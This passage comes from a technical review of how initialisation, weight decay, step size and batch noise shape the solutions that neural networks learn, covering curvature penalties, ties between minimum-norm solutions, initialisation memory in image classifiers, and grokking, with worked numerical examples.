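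Ensembles of finite networks have a second source of spread. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study models with random hidden neurons that never change and output weights that start at zero, so every model starts as the zero function but has a slightly different kernel. Under mild conditions on the random neurons, the average of infinitely many such models equals one infinitely wide model. The variance of the models' predictions at an input is therefore the expected squared gap between a finite model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's.

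This part of the spread shrinks with width. It measures how much extra width would change the prediction, and in general it is not a standard statistical measure of uncertainty. Dern and colleagues also show that a finite ensemble predicts almost the same values as a single model with the same total number of parameters, so averaging has little advantage over using a larger model.

### Removing the starting function

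A random leftover makes predictions worse on average. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the starting functions average to zero, the expected squared error is the squared error from a zero start plus the average square of the leftover. Suppose the true function in the example is 2x, so the correct value at x = 3 is 6. The zero start predicts 4, with a squared error of 4. The other two starts predict 4.6 and 3.4, with squared errors of 1.96 and 6.76. These two errors average 4.36, which is 4 plus 0.6², the square of the leftover at x = 3. One of the two random starts has a smaller error than the zero start, but the training data cannot be used to tell which one.

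Making all the weights tiny would shrink the starting function, but it would also change the kernel and slow training down. Zhang and colleagues propose antisymmetric initialisation instead. It uses two copies of the network with identical starting weights and defines the output as

[f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′)]/√2, with θ′ = θ at the start.

The copies cancel at the start, so the initial output is exactly zero. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the kernel of the pair is unchanged. An earlier method duplicates only the last hidden layer and gives the duplicates opposite output weights. This also makes the initial output zero, but it removes the earlier layers' contribution to the kernel and doubles that of the last two layers.

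On the Boston house price data, with 400 training examples and a hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, the antisymmetric start reduced test error and sped up training. The decomposition into a zero-start answer and a leftover also closely predicted the ordinary network's test outputs. However, the ordinary network started with weights five times the standard Glorot size, which made its starting function unusually large. The antisymmetric start could help much less when the weights are the standard size.

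Starting from the zero function is not always the best choice. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025), Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues train the shifted network f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀) + m(x), so that training can start from any chosen function m. In the infinite-width limit, the function the shifted network learns no longer depends on the random seed. The method requires storing the initial weights and evaluating the initial network alongside the trained one.

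When Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues took m from a network trained on a related task, test error was lower than with a zero start at every dataset size they tried. The gain was largest with 20 or fewer training points. The two tasks shared their lowest-frequency wave, so m already contained part of the target function.

### The least-curvature correction

The kernel norm is an abstract measure, but for a simple network it has a concrete meaning. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, consider a ReLU network with one input and one wide hidden layer. Let g be the trained function. Their theorem states that g is close to the function that fits the data and minimises

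∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))²/ζ(x) dx.

The second derivative g″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so minimising the integral selects the function whose change from the starting function has the least weighted curvature. The integral covers the part of the data range where the weighting function ζ is positive. The gap between the selected function and the trained network shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons.

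The weighting ζ comes from the initial weights. A neuron with weight w and bias b has its kink at x = −b/w. With the same learning rate for all weights, a wide network of this kind learns almost entirely through its output weights, so the kinks hardly move. Suppose the curve needs a change of slope δ near some point and m neurons have kinks there. If they share the work equally, each output weight changes by δ/(m|w|), and the squared changes add up to δ²/(mw²). Bending is therefore cheap where there are many kinks or large incoming weights, and ζ(x) combines the two:

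ζ(x) = (density of kinks at x) × (average w² among neurons with kinks at x).

Different random draws give different weightings:

- If w and b are uniform on symmetric intervals and the range of b is wide enough, ζ is constant over the data. The correction is then a natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that has no curvature at its ends.
- If w and b are normal with variance 1, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². The same curvature costs 25 times as much at x = 2 as at x = 0.
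- If the variance of b is reduced to 0.1, the curvature at x = 1 costs 121 times as much as at x = 0, so the network bends mostly near zero.

The theorem also shows that kinks in the starting function f₀ between the data points remain after training, because training makes only the correction to f₀ smooth. With an antisymmetric start, f₀ is zero, so the preference for low curvature applies to the trained function itself.

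Jin and Montúfar prove a similar result for networks with several input variables, using a more complicated measure of curvature. If the weighting is constant, the correction is a sum of terms λⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³, one for each training point, plus a linear function.

The theorem holds only after a suitable straight line has been subtracted from the targets, because adding a line to a function does not change its curvature. Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, remove this condition by adding two terms to the quantity that training minimises. One is the square of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right. The other depends on how the curve's height compares with its change in slope.

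These terms penalise straight lines. If every w starts at 1 or −1, the penalty for a constant correction c is 4c² divided by the average of b², even though the correction has no curvature. A U-shaped curve can have a lower penalty for data above the horizontal axis, and an inverted U can for data below it. When Liang and Montúfar moved the same dataset up and down, the trained curves changed shape accordingly. The curves matched the natural cubic spline only for particular data, contrary to what several earlier papers had suggested.

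The 2024 paper also covers mirror flow, a version of gradient flow that uses a different measure of distance between weight settings. In ordinary linear models, changing this measure generally changes the solution. In infinitely wide networks, the change usually has no effect, because each weight moves so little that any smooth measure of distance behaves like the ordinary one.

Rescaling the distance along with the width restores the effect. For networks with the activation |z|, the starting distribution then determines where curvature is heavily penalised. The choice of distance determines how the penalty grows with the amount of curvature, and can favour either a few sharp bends or many moderate ones.

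### Why slow patterns come first

The kernel also determines the order in which a network learns. If the straight-line model has two training points, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, the kernel matrix K(X, X) has 1.25 on its diagonal and 0.75 elsewhere. Equal errors at the two points shrink like e^(−2t), where t is training time, while opposite errors shrink like e^(−t/2). By the time equal errors have fallen to 1% of their initial size, opposite errors are still at 32%.

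The patterns of error that shrink without changing shape are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and its eigenvalues are the rates at which they shrink. On 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was about 42 times the second largest. Its eigenvector was almost constant across the images, so the network corrects the overall level of its outputs long before it learns to distinguish the images.

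For many common kernels, patterns that vary slowly with the input have larger eigenvalues than those that vary quickly. Training therefore favours slow patterns, which is called spectral bias. This bias affects which solution training selects as well as how fast it gets there, because the squared kernel norm divides the square of each pattern's coefficient by its eigenvalue. Suppose a slow wave and a fast wave have the same values at every training point. The data then determine only the sum of their coefficients. If the slow wave's eigenvalue is four times the fast wave's, a zero-start network gives 80% of the sum to the slow wave and 20% to the fast one, however long it trains.

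The part of the starting function f₀ that remains after training consists mostly of fast patterns. A network can largely reconstruct the slow parts of f₀ from their values at the training points, so training removes them, but the fast parts remain between the points. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with ten training points and a large random start, these fast parts made the trained curve oscillate.

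The activation function affects how strong the bias is. In a shallow ReLU network with constant ζ, the implicit penalty depends on the squared second derivative, so doubling a wave's frequency at the same height multiplies the penalty by 16. Jin and Montúfar extend their theorem to some other activations. For the square of a ReLU, the third derivative replaces the second, and doubling the frequency multiplies the penalty by 64. The extension requires the activation's output to be proportional to a fixed power of the input when the input is positive, so it does not cover tanh.

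Stopping early strengthens the preference for smooth functions. Jin and Montúfar show that after t steps the network is close to the function that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on the weighted curvature of the correction, with the penalty's strength proportional to 1/t. The smoothing weakens as training continues, but training still selects the function with the least weighted curvature in its correction among those that fit the data.

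### Finite width and learned features

In a finite network, the kernel depends on the seed and changes during training. In experiments by Jacot and colleagues, the kernel grew noticeably within 200 steps at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 digit images and found that the relative change in the kernel fell roughly in proportion to 1/width. They also found that the linear approximation worked well for some practical architectures, including a wide residual network, whose layers add their outputs to their inputs.

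The infinite-width kernel also has a more basic limitation. It does not depend on the targets, so it cannot adapt to the few inputs that matter, whereas networks in the rich regime can. According to Jin and Montúfar, Maennel and colleagues showed in 2018 that when shallow ReLU networks start close to zero, their neurons settle into a limited set of features that depends on the data and not on the width. The curvature theorem does not apply in that case because it requires the kinks to stay where they started.

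Under the rescaled distances of Liang and Montúfar, the kernel that governs training can change substantially even though every weight stays close to its starting value.

The formula also fails for classification with the usual logistic or cross-entropy loss, since reaching zero loss would require infinitely large weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wide network might still stay close to its starting point if training stops early enough. They also tested antisymmetric initialisation where the theory does not apply, training a network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons on handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss. It again sped up training and improved test accuracy, which suggests that the starting function can harm such networks too, even though the formula cannot be used to calculate how much of it remains.

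## Which solution does a penalty on large weights select?

In a linear model, any positive penalty on the squared weights leaves exactly one solution, whatever the starting weights. Take the training example with input (1, 2) and target 5 again, and minimise

½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

The minimum is at (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). With λ = 0.1 this is (0.98, 1.96), and as λ shrinks towards zero it approaches the minimum-norm solution, (1, 2). Without a penalty, the part of the starting weights along (2, −1) never changed. The penalty multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the influence of the starting weights eventually disappears. The penalty also makes the fit inexact, and with λ = 0.1 the output is 4.90 instead of 5.

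In a linear model, the penalty selects a single solution because the penalised loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. With the same penalty, a neural network's loss can have several lowest points, at which the network computes different functions.

### From squared weights to changes of slope

Consider a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. A neuron aσ(wx + b) has a kink at x = −b/w, where it changes the slope of the curve by a|w|. Suppose the penalty is ½(a² + w²) for each neuron and the biases are free. Rescaling the weights by a positive number c, without changing the function, turns the penalty into

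½(a²/c² + c²w²).

For a fixed slope change of size |a||w|, the penalty (a² + w²)/2 is lowest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |a||w|. For example, if a neuron changes the slope by 2, its penalty is 8.125 when a = 4 and w = ½, 2.5 when a = 2 and w = 1, and 2 when both weights are √2.

Once every neuron has balanced weights, the whole penalty equals the total change of slope along the curve, ∫|f″(x)| dx. For a curve made of straight pieces, this is the sum of the absolute changes of slope at its kinks. The penalty on squared weights becomes a penalty on absolute changes of slope because each change of slope is a product of two weights.

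Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that the smallest penalty with which a network can represent f is exactly the larger of ∫|f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|, the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right. The second quantity matters for curves that are nearly straight. A line of slope s has no kinks, so the integral is zero, but the network needs two opposing neurons to produce the line, and their penalty is 2|s|. Many later papers add an unpenalised straight line to the network, which leaves only the integral, the total change of slope.

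Under this penalty, the number of neurons hardly matters once it exceeds the number of data points. For example, the penalty is 4 for any U-shaped curve whose slope rises from −2 to 2, whether the curve has two corners or 2,000.

This result depends on training both layers. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019), in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, keep a random first layer fixed and penalise only the output weights. The network then cannot rebalance its layers, and the penalty acts on the squared second derivative, as in the kernel regime. This squared penalty is smaller for gradual bends. Changing the slope by 2 evenly over an interval of length ½ gives a penalty of 8, while spreading the change over length 1 gives 4. A penalty on the absolute second derivative is 2 in both cases.

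With several inputs, each neuron's kink lies along a line or plane instead of at a point. Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the correct formula for the penalty in this case. It uses the Radon transform, which records the integral of a function over every line or plane. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, proved that data-fitting problems with penalties based on this transform have solutions that a finite network with one hidden layer can represent. Savarese and colleagues showed that adding up the sizes of all the second derivatives does not give the penalty. Their counterexample is a bump-shaped function for which any such measure, suitably averaged, is zero, although the network needs nonzero weights to produce it.

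### Four points and a tie

More than one curve through the data can have the smallest penalty on absolute changes of slope. For example, joining the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2. This curve has a kink of size 1 at x = 1 and another at x = 2, so its penalty is 2. A curve that stays at zero until x = 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 also passes through all four points. It has a single kink of size 2, so its penalty is also 2.

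The connect-the-dots curve needs two neurons with a = w = 1, and the other curve needs one neuron with a = w = √2. The squared weights sum to 4 in both networks.

No curve through the points can have a smaller penalty. The average slope is 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so the slope must change by at least 2 in between. Any curve through the points whose slope rises from 0 to 2 without ever falling achieves this minimum. These curves are identical outside the interval from 1 to 2 but can differ inside it. At x = 1.5, they can take any value from 0 to 0.5.

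Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) show in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* when networks with a free straight line have more than one minimum-penalty solution. The connect-the-dots curve always has the lowest possible penalty, and other curves tie with it if and only if it bends in the same direction at two neighbouring data points. If the last point in the example moves from (3, 3) to (3, 1), the slopes become 0, 1 and 0. The curve now bends up and then down, so connecting the dots is the only minimum-penalty solution.

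Ties are common because real data often bend in the same direction at neighbouring points. When several solutions tie for the lowest penalised loss, the starting weights can determine which one training reaches. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points with a very weak penalty. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but they learned different curves. These networks differed in width as well as in their random starts, whereas Nakhleh and colleagues varied only the start. They trained three networks on the same five points and obtained three different curves with the same minimum penalty.

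Three runs show that the initialisation affects the outcome, but they are too few to show that all the tied curves are equally likely, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that gradient descent has no bias towards a particular solution.

### How a second task breaks the tie

Nakhleh and colleagues then gave the network a second output, with random targets at the same five inputs. The first output was now the connect-the-dots curve from all three random starts, even though the second task was unrelated to the first.

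The two outputs share the hidden neurons, so a kink that changes their slopes by s and t adds √(s² + t²) to the penalty, which is less than |s| + |t|. The penalty is therefore lower when both outputs bend at the same place. Suppose the second task in the four-point example has the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, so that its slope changes by +1 at x = 1 and by −1 at x = 2. If both outputs connect the dots, they share two kinks that add √2 each, for a total of 2.83. If the first output instead bends once at x = 1.5, it shares no kink with the second, and the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

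Solutions can now tie only if the slope changes of all the tasks are in the same proportions and directions at two neighbouring points. If there are two or more tasks and the targets are drawn from a continuous distribution, this has probability zero.

The exact theorem covers only networks with one input. For several inputs, Nakhleh and colleagues show that the penalty on any one task's output weights is approximately quadratic when there are many tasks in random order. This follows from the expansion √(v² + c²) ≈ c + v²/(2c), where v is a neuron's output weight for one task and c is the combined size of its weights for the others. A quadratic penalty over a fixed set of neurons has a single minimum, as in the linear model. In an experiment with eight points in the plane, training on one task produced very different surfaces with equal penalties. Adding 100 tasks with random targets made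 the surfaces nearly identical.

### How penalising the biases breaks the tie

The derivation above left the biases out of the penalty, and practitioners often do the same. Including them changes the answer. The cheapest version of a neuron now costs |a|√(w² + b²). Since its kink is at x = −b/w, this equals

(size of the slope change) × √(1 + x²),

so kinks cost more the further they are from zero. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved this formula for networks with a free straight line. They also proved that, with this penalty, only one curve through the data has the lowest cost.

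In the four-point example, the penalty is √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 for the two kinks of the connect-the-dots curve and 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61 for the single kink at x = 1.5. The single kink has the lower penalty because √(1 + x²) curves upwards, so replacing two kinks of the same sign with one at their average position reduces the total. Penalising the biases therefore removes the tie by selecting the curve with the value 0 at x = 1.5. Adding a second task also removes the tie, but it selects the curve with the value 0.5, at the opposite end of the range.

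Boursier and Flammarion also show that the selected curve often has the fewest kinks of any curve that fits the data. Exceptions occur only when six or more consecutive points bend in the same direction. For classification with one input, the maximum-margin solution always has the fewest kinks.

The difference in penalty depends on where the data lie. In the example, the single kink's penalty is about 1.2% lower. If all four points move 100 units to the right, the difference shrinks to about one part in a billion, because √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line far from zero. The minimum is still unique in theory, but a difference that small would have little effect on actual training.

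In an experiment with 200 neurons, Boursier and Flammarion obtained a curve with two kinks, the fewest possible for their data, when the penalty included the biases. When it left them out, the kinks were scattered and part of the curve was almost smooth. With small starting weights, however, both penalties gave curves with few kinks. Small starting weights can thus favour few kinks even when the biases are not penalised, much as they favoured sparse solutions in diagonal networks.

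### Weight decay with noisy training

The theorems so far describe the minima of a penalised loss, but gradient descent might not reach them. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) analyses the training process itself. In its model, each step uses one random training example, shrinks all the weights and biases, and adds a small random disturbance. The network has one very wide hidden layer, and its output is the average of its neurons' outputs.

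Liang and colleagues build on a 2018 proof by Mei and colleagues that the distribution of neurons in such a network settles into a single final form. Under mild conditions, this form does not depend on the distribution of the starting weights. The proof relies on the disturbance to make the quantity that training minimises strictly convex, like the bowl in the linear model.

Liang and colleagues show that as the disturbance approaches zero, the neurons line up along a limited number of directions. Neurons whose weights and biases point in the same direction have their kinks in the same place, so they act as one neuron. They call this effective width collapse. The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a straight boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, counting the case where one group is empty. For n points on a line, P = n, so a network trained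 on four points acts like one with at most seven neurons, however wide it is. The strength of the weight decay limits how steep the learned function can be, but does not affect the bound on the number of directions.

Liang and colleagues also locate the kinks exactly in some cases with two data points. Suppose the inputs are 10 and −10 and have the same target. A constant function would fit both points, but this network has no unpenalised output bias, so it would have to build the constant from penalised biases. According to the theorem, kinks can occur only at 0.1 and −0.1. If the weight decay is weak, the fit with the smallest penalty is a V-shaped curve with a short flat bottom, where the output is only about 2% of the target. With an unpenalised output bias, the network could fit the constant without any penalty.

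The theorem does not fully settle which solution training selects, because Liang and colleagues could not prove that the learned function approaches a single limit as the disturbance vanishes. They instead describe the properties that every possible limit must have. Their main experiment also differs from the theory because it added no random disturbance. They trained 1,000 neurons on nine points for two million steps, and the neurons that still had noticeable weights formed a few clusters, each less than 0.05 degrees across. But the starting weights had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and very small starting weights can make neurons line up even without weight decay, so weight decay may not be the only cause of the clusters.

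### Replacing a penalty with a parameterisation

Training can also favour chosen values without a penalty in the loss. In *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) start from the preference they want and work out how the weights should enter the model to produce it.

They start with a weight written as a product, w = uv. Gradient flow preserves the difference (u² − v²)/2, which is the same kind of quantity as the layer imbalance δ. A finite step instead multiplies this difference by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w. As long as random examples or noisy targets keep g away from zero, and the steps are not too large, the difference shrinks towards zero. Noise thus pushes training towards balanced pairs, which in this parameterisation favour w = 0.

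To favour the values 1 and −1 instead, Aladrah and colleagues write each weight as

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3).

At u = 0 and v = ±1, this gives w = ±1, and the slopes of w with respect to u and v are both zero. A gradient step then leaves w unchanged, however noisy the gradient is. At other values on the line u = 0, noise keeps w moving. Under suitable conditions, the random steps also drive u to zero, so weights tend to end up at 1 or −1.

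The test problem was to recover the interactions between 60 two-valued spins, a standard model of magnetism. There are 1,770 pairs of spins, and each pair has an interaction of 1 or −1. The training data consisted of the energies of 1,062 random arrangements, so the problem has many exact solutions if the interactions can be any real numbers. Aladrah and colleagues compared three methods by adding up the errors over all the pairs:

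- Plain training had a total error of about 893, or roughly 0.5 per pair.
- An explicit penalty proportional to (w² − 1)² reduced the total to about 2 × 10⁻¹².
- The new parameterisation, without a penalty, reduced it to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Plain training failed because the minimum-norm solution, which it approaches when started at zero, does not have interactions of 1 and −1. The other two methods had the correct pair of values built in. The new parameterisation also needed noise with a standard deviation 0.6 times that of the targets. Aladrah and colleagues chose the settings for all three methods by comparing a trial run with the true interactions, which would be impossible in a real application.

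### Estimating an implicit penalty

For most training procedures, nobody has derived the implicit preference mathematically. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the trained weights. At a minimum of a loss plus a penalty, the gradients of the two terms cancel. So when training without a penalty stops at weights where the loss gradient is not zero, Rudoler and colleagues search a chosen family of penalties for the one whose gradient comes closest to cancelling it.

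In the linear example, stopping gradient descent after one step gives the same weights as training to the end with a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) and λ = 5. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step reaches (0.5, 1). The output there is 2.5 too low, so the negative loss gradient is 2.5 times (1, 2). The gradient of the penalty is λ times (0.5, 1). Training with the penalty ends where these two are equal, which is at this point when λ = 5. The equivalent λ is 1.67 after two steps and 0.71 after three, and it approaches zero as training continues.

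This version of the method cannot explain a choice between exact solutions. Training from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8), where the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is also zero, even though the starting point affected the result. Rudoler and colleagues also have a version that uses the steps taken during training. They used it to measure the effect of a finite step size by comparing each step with the path of gradient flow. The result matched an earlier theoretical prediction that larger steps act like a stronger penalty on the squared gradient of the loss.

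The method also recovered known mixtures of absolute-value and squared-weight penalties from deep ReLU networks trained with them, and it was accurate at intermediate penalty strengths. Very weak penalties affected the weights too little to be identified, and very strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the two kinds of penalty became hard to distinguish.

Rudoler and colleagues then applied the method to dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. In linear models, theory relates dropout to a squared-weight penalty whose strength adapts to the data. But in networks trained on handwritten digits, the best-fitting simple squared-weight penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient. Networks retrained from the same starting weights with that penalty in place of dropout did not match the original networks' test performance.

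## When does training forget its initial weights?

In the linear model, gradient descent with weight decay fits the data long before the influence of the starting weights disappears. Take the training input (1, 2) with target 5 again, start at (3, 0), and use a step size of 0.1 with λ = 0.01. The start splits into two perpendicular parts:

(3, 0) = 0.6·(1, 2) + 1.2·(2, −1)

The training error depends only on the first part and roughly halves at each step, so ten steps bring the output to 4.99. Only weight decay changes the second part, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ = 0.999 at each step. The minimum-norm solution gives 1 on the input (1, 0), but the output there is still 3.37 after ten steps, 1.88 after 1,000 and 1.01 after 5,000.

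If the step sizes are η₁, …, η_K, the share of the second part that remains after K steps is

(1 − η₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Kλ) ≈ exp(−λ(η₁ + … + η_K)),

because 1 − z is close to e^(−z) when z is small. How much of the start remains therefore depends on the strength of the weight decay multiplied by the summed step sizes. A good fit to the training data tells us nothing about it.

### Test accuracy at 25 initialisation scales

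In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much initialisation still matters in trained image classifiers. They trained networks at several initialisation scales, averaged the test accuracy over the seeds at each scale, and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. They call this difference initialisation memory.

Their main experiment used ResNet-9, a nine-layer residual network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It covered 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard start, five batch sizes and ten seeds, with five optimisers:

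- plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches
- SGD with momentum, which also uses past gradients
- Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient
- AdamW, which adds separate weight decay to Adam
- Muon, which evens out the singular values of each layer's update.

That makes 6,250 networks, each trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) with a step size that started at 0.001 and gradually fell.

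With plain SGD at batch size 128, average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every initialisation scale, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, an initialisation memory of about 26 points. The memory was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Networks that started with larger weights still had larger weights after training with plain SGD, whereas the other three optimisers produced similar weight norms from every initialisation scale. Momentum halved the memory at batch size 16 but barely changed it at 128.

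Weight decay can't explain the difference between the optimisers. Adam used none, and AdamW and Muon used so little that, by the formula above, it shrank the contribution of the initial weights by less than 1%.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside these networks, is probably part of the explanation. Multiplying a normalised layer's weights by c leaves its output unchanged but divides the gradient by c, so a plain gradient step is c² times smaller relative to the weights. The largest starting weights are 25 times the smallest, so SGD initially changes their direction about 625 times more slowly. Adam's step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so its slowdown is only about 25-fold. If this explanation is right, plain SGD from large initial weights resembles lazy training.

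Initialisation memory cannot show whether two seeds at the same scale lead to different functions, because it averages over seeds and because two networks with equal accuracy can misclassify different images. Das and colleagues varied only the overall scale of the weights, not the balance between layers or the distribution of the biases. They also used only one dataset and one family of architectures.

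In deeper networks, the measure mixes the choice among solutions that fit the training data with failure to fit that data. With 56 layers, the memory under plain SGD was 24.2 points, but training accuracy at the largest scale was only 61%, so the low test accuracy there reflects failed training more than the choice of solution.

### Longer training, larger steps and penalties

Longer training did not reduce the dependence on initialisation. Das and colleagues ran plain SGD for 5,000 epochs at a constant step size of 0.001, and the memory at batch size 128 stayed at about 26 points. This control used one seed at each of five scales.

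Larger steps reduced the memory of the initial weights, especially with small batches. Raising the initial step size from 0.001 to 0.1 cut this memory from 22.8 to 4.5 points at batch size 16, and from about 26 to 8.1 points at batch size 128. A step size of 0.01 combined with a squared-weight penalty (λ = 0.01) cut it to 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

A standard tuned recipe removed the dependence on scale at batch size 128. It used SGD at a step size of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay and random shifts and reflections of the images. Average test accuracy was 94.2% at both the smallest and largest scales, the only two tested. At batch size 16, some runs almost diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered.

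### Three clocks

To explain these results, Das and colleagues propose three "clocks", sums that grow during training. The clock for weight decay is λ times the sum of the step sizes, which is the exponent derived above.

At batch size 128, 300 epochs take 93,900 steps. With a step size of 0.01 and a weak penalty of λ = 0.001, the product of the number of steps, the step size and λ is 93,900 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.94. Any part of the initial weights that the training data don't constrain then shrinks to e^(−0.94), or 39% of its initial size. With λ = 0.005, the product is 4.7 and only 0.9% remains. The measured memory of the initial weights was 17.4 points with λ = 0.001 and 0.9 points with λ = 0.005.

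The same calculation for other runs in the paper gives this comparison:

| Batch size | Step size | λ | Clock | Share of start left | Initialisation memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 63% | 21.1 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 39% | 18.5 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 39% | 17.4 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3.8 | 2% | 6.6 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
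| 16 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.06% | 2.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.01% | 0.3 |

The two runs at 0.94 have different step sizes and penalties but nearly the same memory. The run at 7.5 is out of order, so the clock is only a rough guide. All but the last row come from a single seed. The calculation also ignores the gradual fall in the step size. Including it roughly halves every sum, so the weak penalty leaves 62% of the initial weights and the strong one leaves 9%.

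Momentum makes training forget its initial weights faster. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a forgetting time of about (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps for linear models, where β is the momentum coefficient, η the learning rate and λ the weight-decay coefficient. The tuned recipe had β = 0.9, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, which gives 2,000 steps. Training lasted about 62,600 steps, long enough to remove almost all of the weight components that only weight decay acts on.

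The second clock, for the noise from random batches, is the sum of η²/b over training steps, where b is the batch size. In the product model w = uv, each finite step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the loss, and the random part of g² is proportional to 1/b. For slow SGD at batch size 128, the sum is only 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, which would explain why longer training made no difference. With a step size of 0.01 and batch size 16, the sum reaches 4.7, and the memory in that run was 9.7 points.

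*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network* (Lyu and Zhu, 2023) finds that batch noise similarly weakens the influence of the initial weights in linear networks with more than one layer. The effect vanishes with a single layer, as the nearest-solution rule requires. The argument for the effect is partly qualitative, but in the paper's experiments SGD ended closer to the minimum-norm solution than full-batch gradient descent did at every initial scale tested.

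The third clock, for Adam and similar optimisers, is the sum of the step sizes alone. Adam multiplies the slopes for u and v by different factors, p and q, so one step changes u² − v² by about −2ηguv(p − q). In plain gradient descent p = q, so this term is zero and only a much smaller η² term remains. The three clocks have different units and unknown constants, so we can't use them to calculate how many times faster Adam is than SGD.

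Adam can also stop before it has removed the influence of the initial weights. Das and colleagues minimised (uv − 1)² from u = 1 and v = 6, where u² − v² = −35. Full-batch Adam brought this difference to about −27 and then stalled, because the gradient vanishes when uv = 1. With noisy batches, the gradient kept changing and the difference shrank to about zero.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new data for a long time before improving, often abruptly. Power and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2022 after observing it in networks learning arithmetic. If the true weights are (1, 2), the linear example shows a gradual version of grokking, because training takes ten steps to fit the data and thousands to predict the output for (1, 0).

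Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to starting weights that are too large. Suppose the weight norm starts at W₀, solutions that generalise have a norm of about W_c, and weight decay of strength λ does all the shrinking. The norm after time t is then W₀e^(−λt), and it reaches W_c at

t = ln(W₀/W_c)/λ.

They tested this by training a tanh network to imitate another network of the same shape. When its initial weights were twice the standard size, the network failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay and sooner with strong decay. The time it took to fit the training data did not depend on the decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. When the initial weights were half the standard size, the network generalised quickly with or without weight decay. Large initial weights also delayed generalisation on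 small sets of digit images, film reviews and molecules.

A smaller norm does not by itself explain better predictions. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out that many networks can represent the same classifier at any norm, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant only rescales the output. The norm must therefore matter through its effect on training.

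They analyse such networks when the initial weights are a large number α times a fixed vector, the initial output is zero and the weight decay is weak. Early in training, the weights stay close to αe^(−λt) times that vector. While this factor is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, so the network remains at the kernel solution. The factor falls to 1 at

t = (ln α)/λ.

From then on, the network can fit the data only if its weights change direction substantially. The proof shows that, for very large α, the network is still at the kernel solution at 99% of this time. By 101%, it is close to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum-norm solution, or for a maximum-margin solution in classification. The switch can therefore look sudden even though the weights shrink steadily.

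In one experiment, a matrix factorisation was trained to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted those entries in about ten steps, but the error on the others dropped only after about a million. The formula is exact only in the limit of large α, but its estimate of 230,000 steps is the right order of magnitude.

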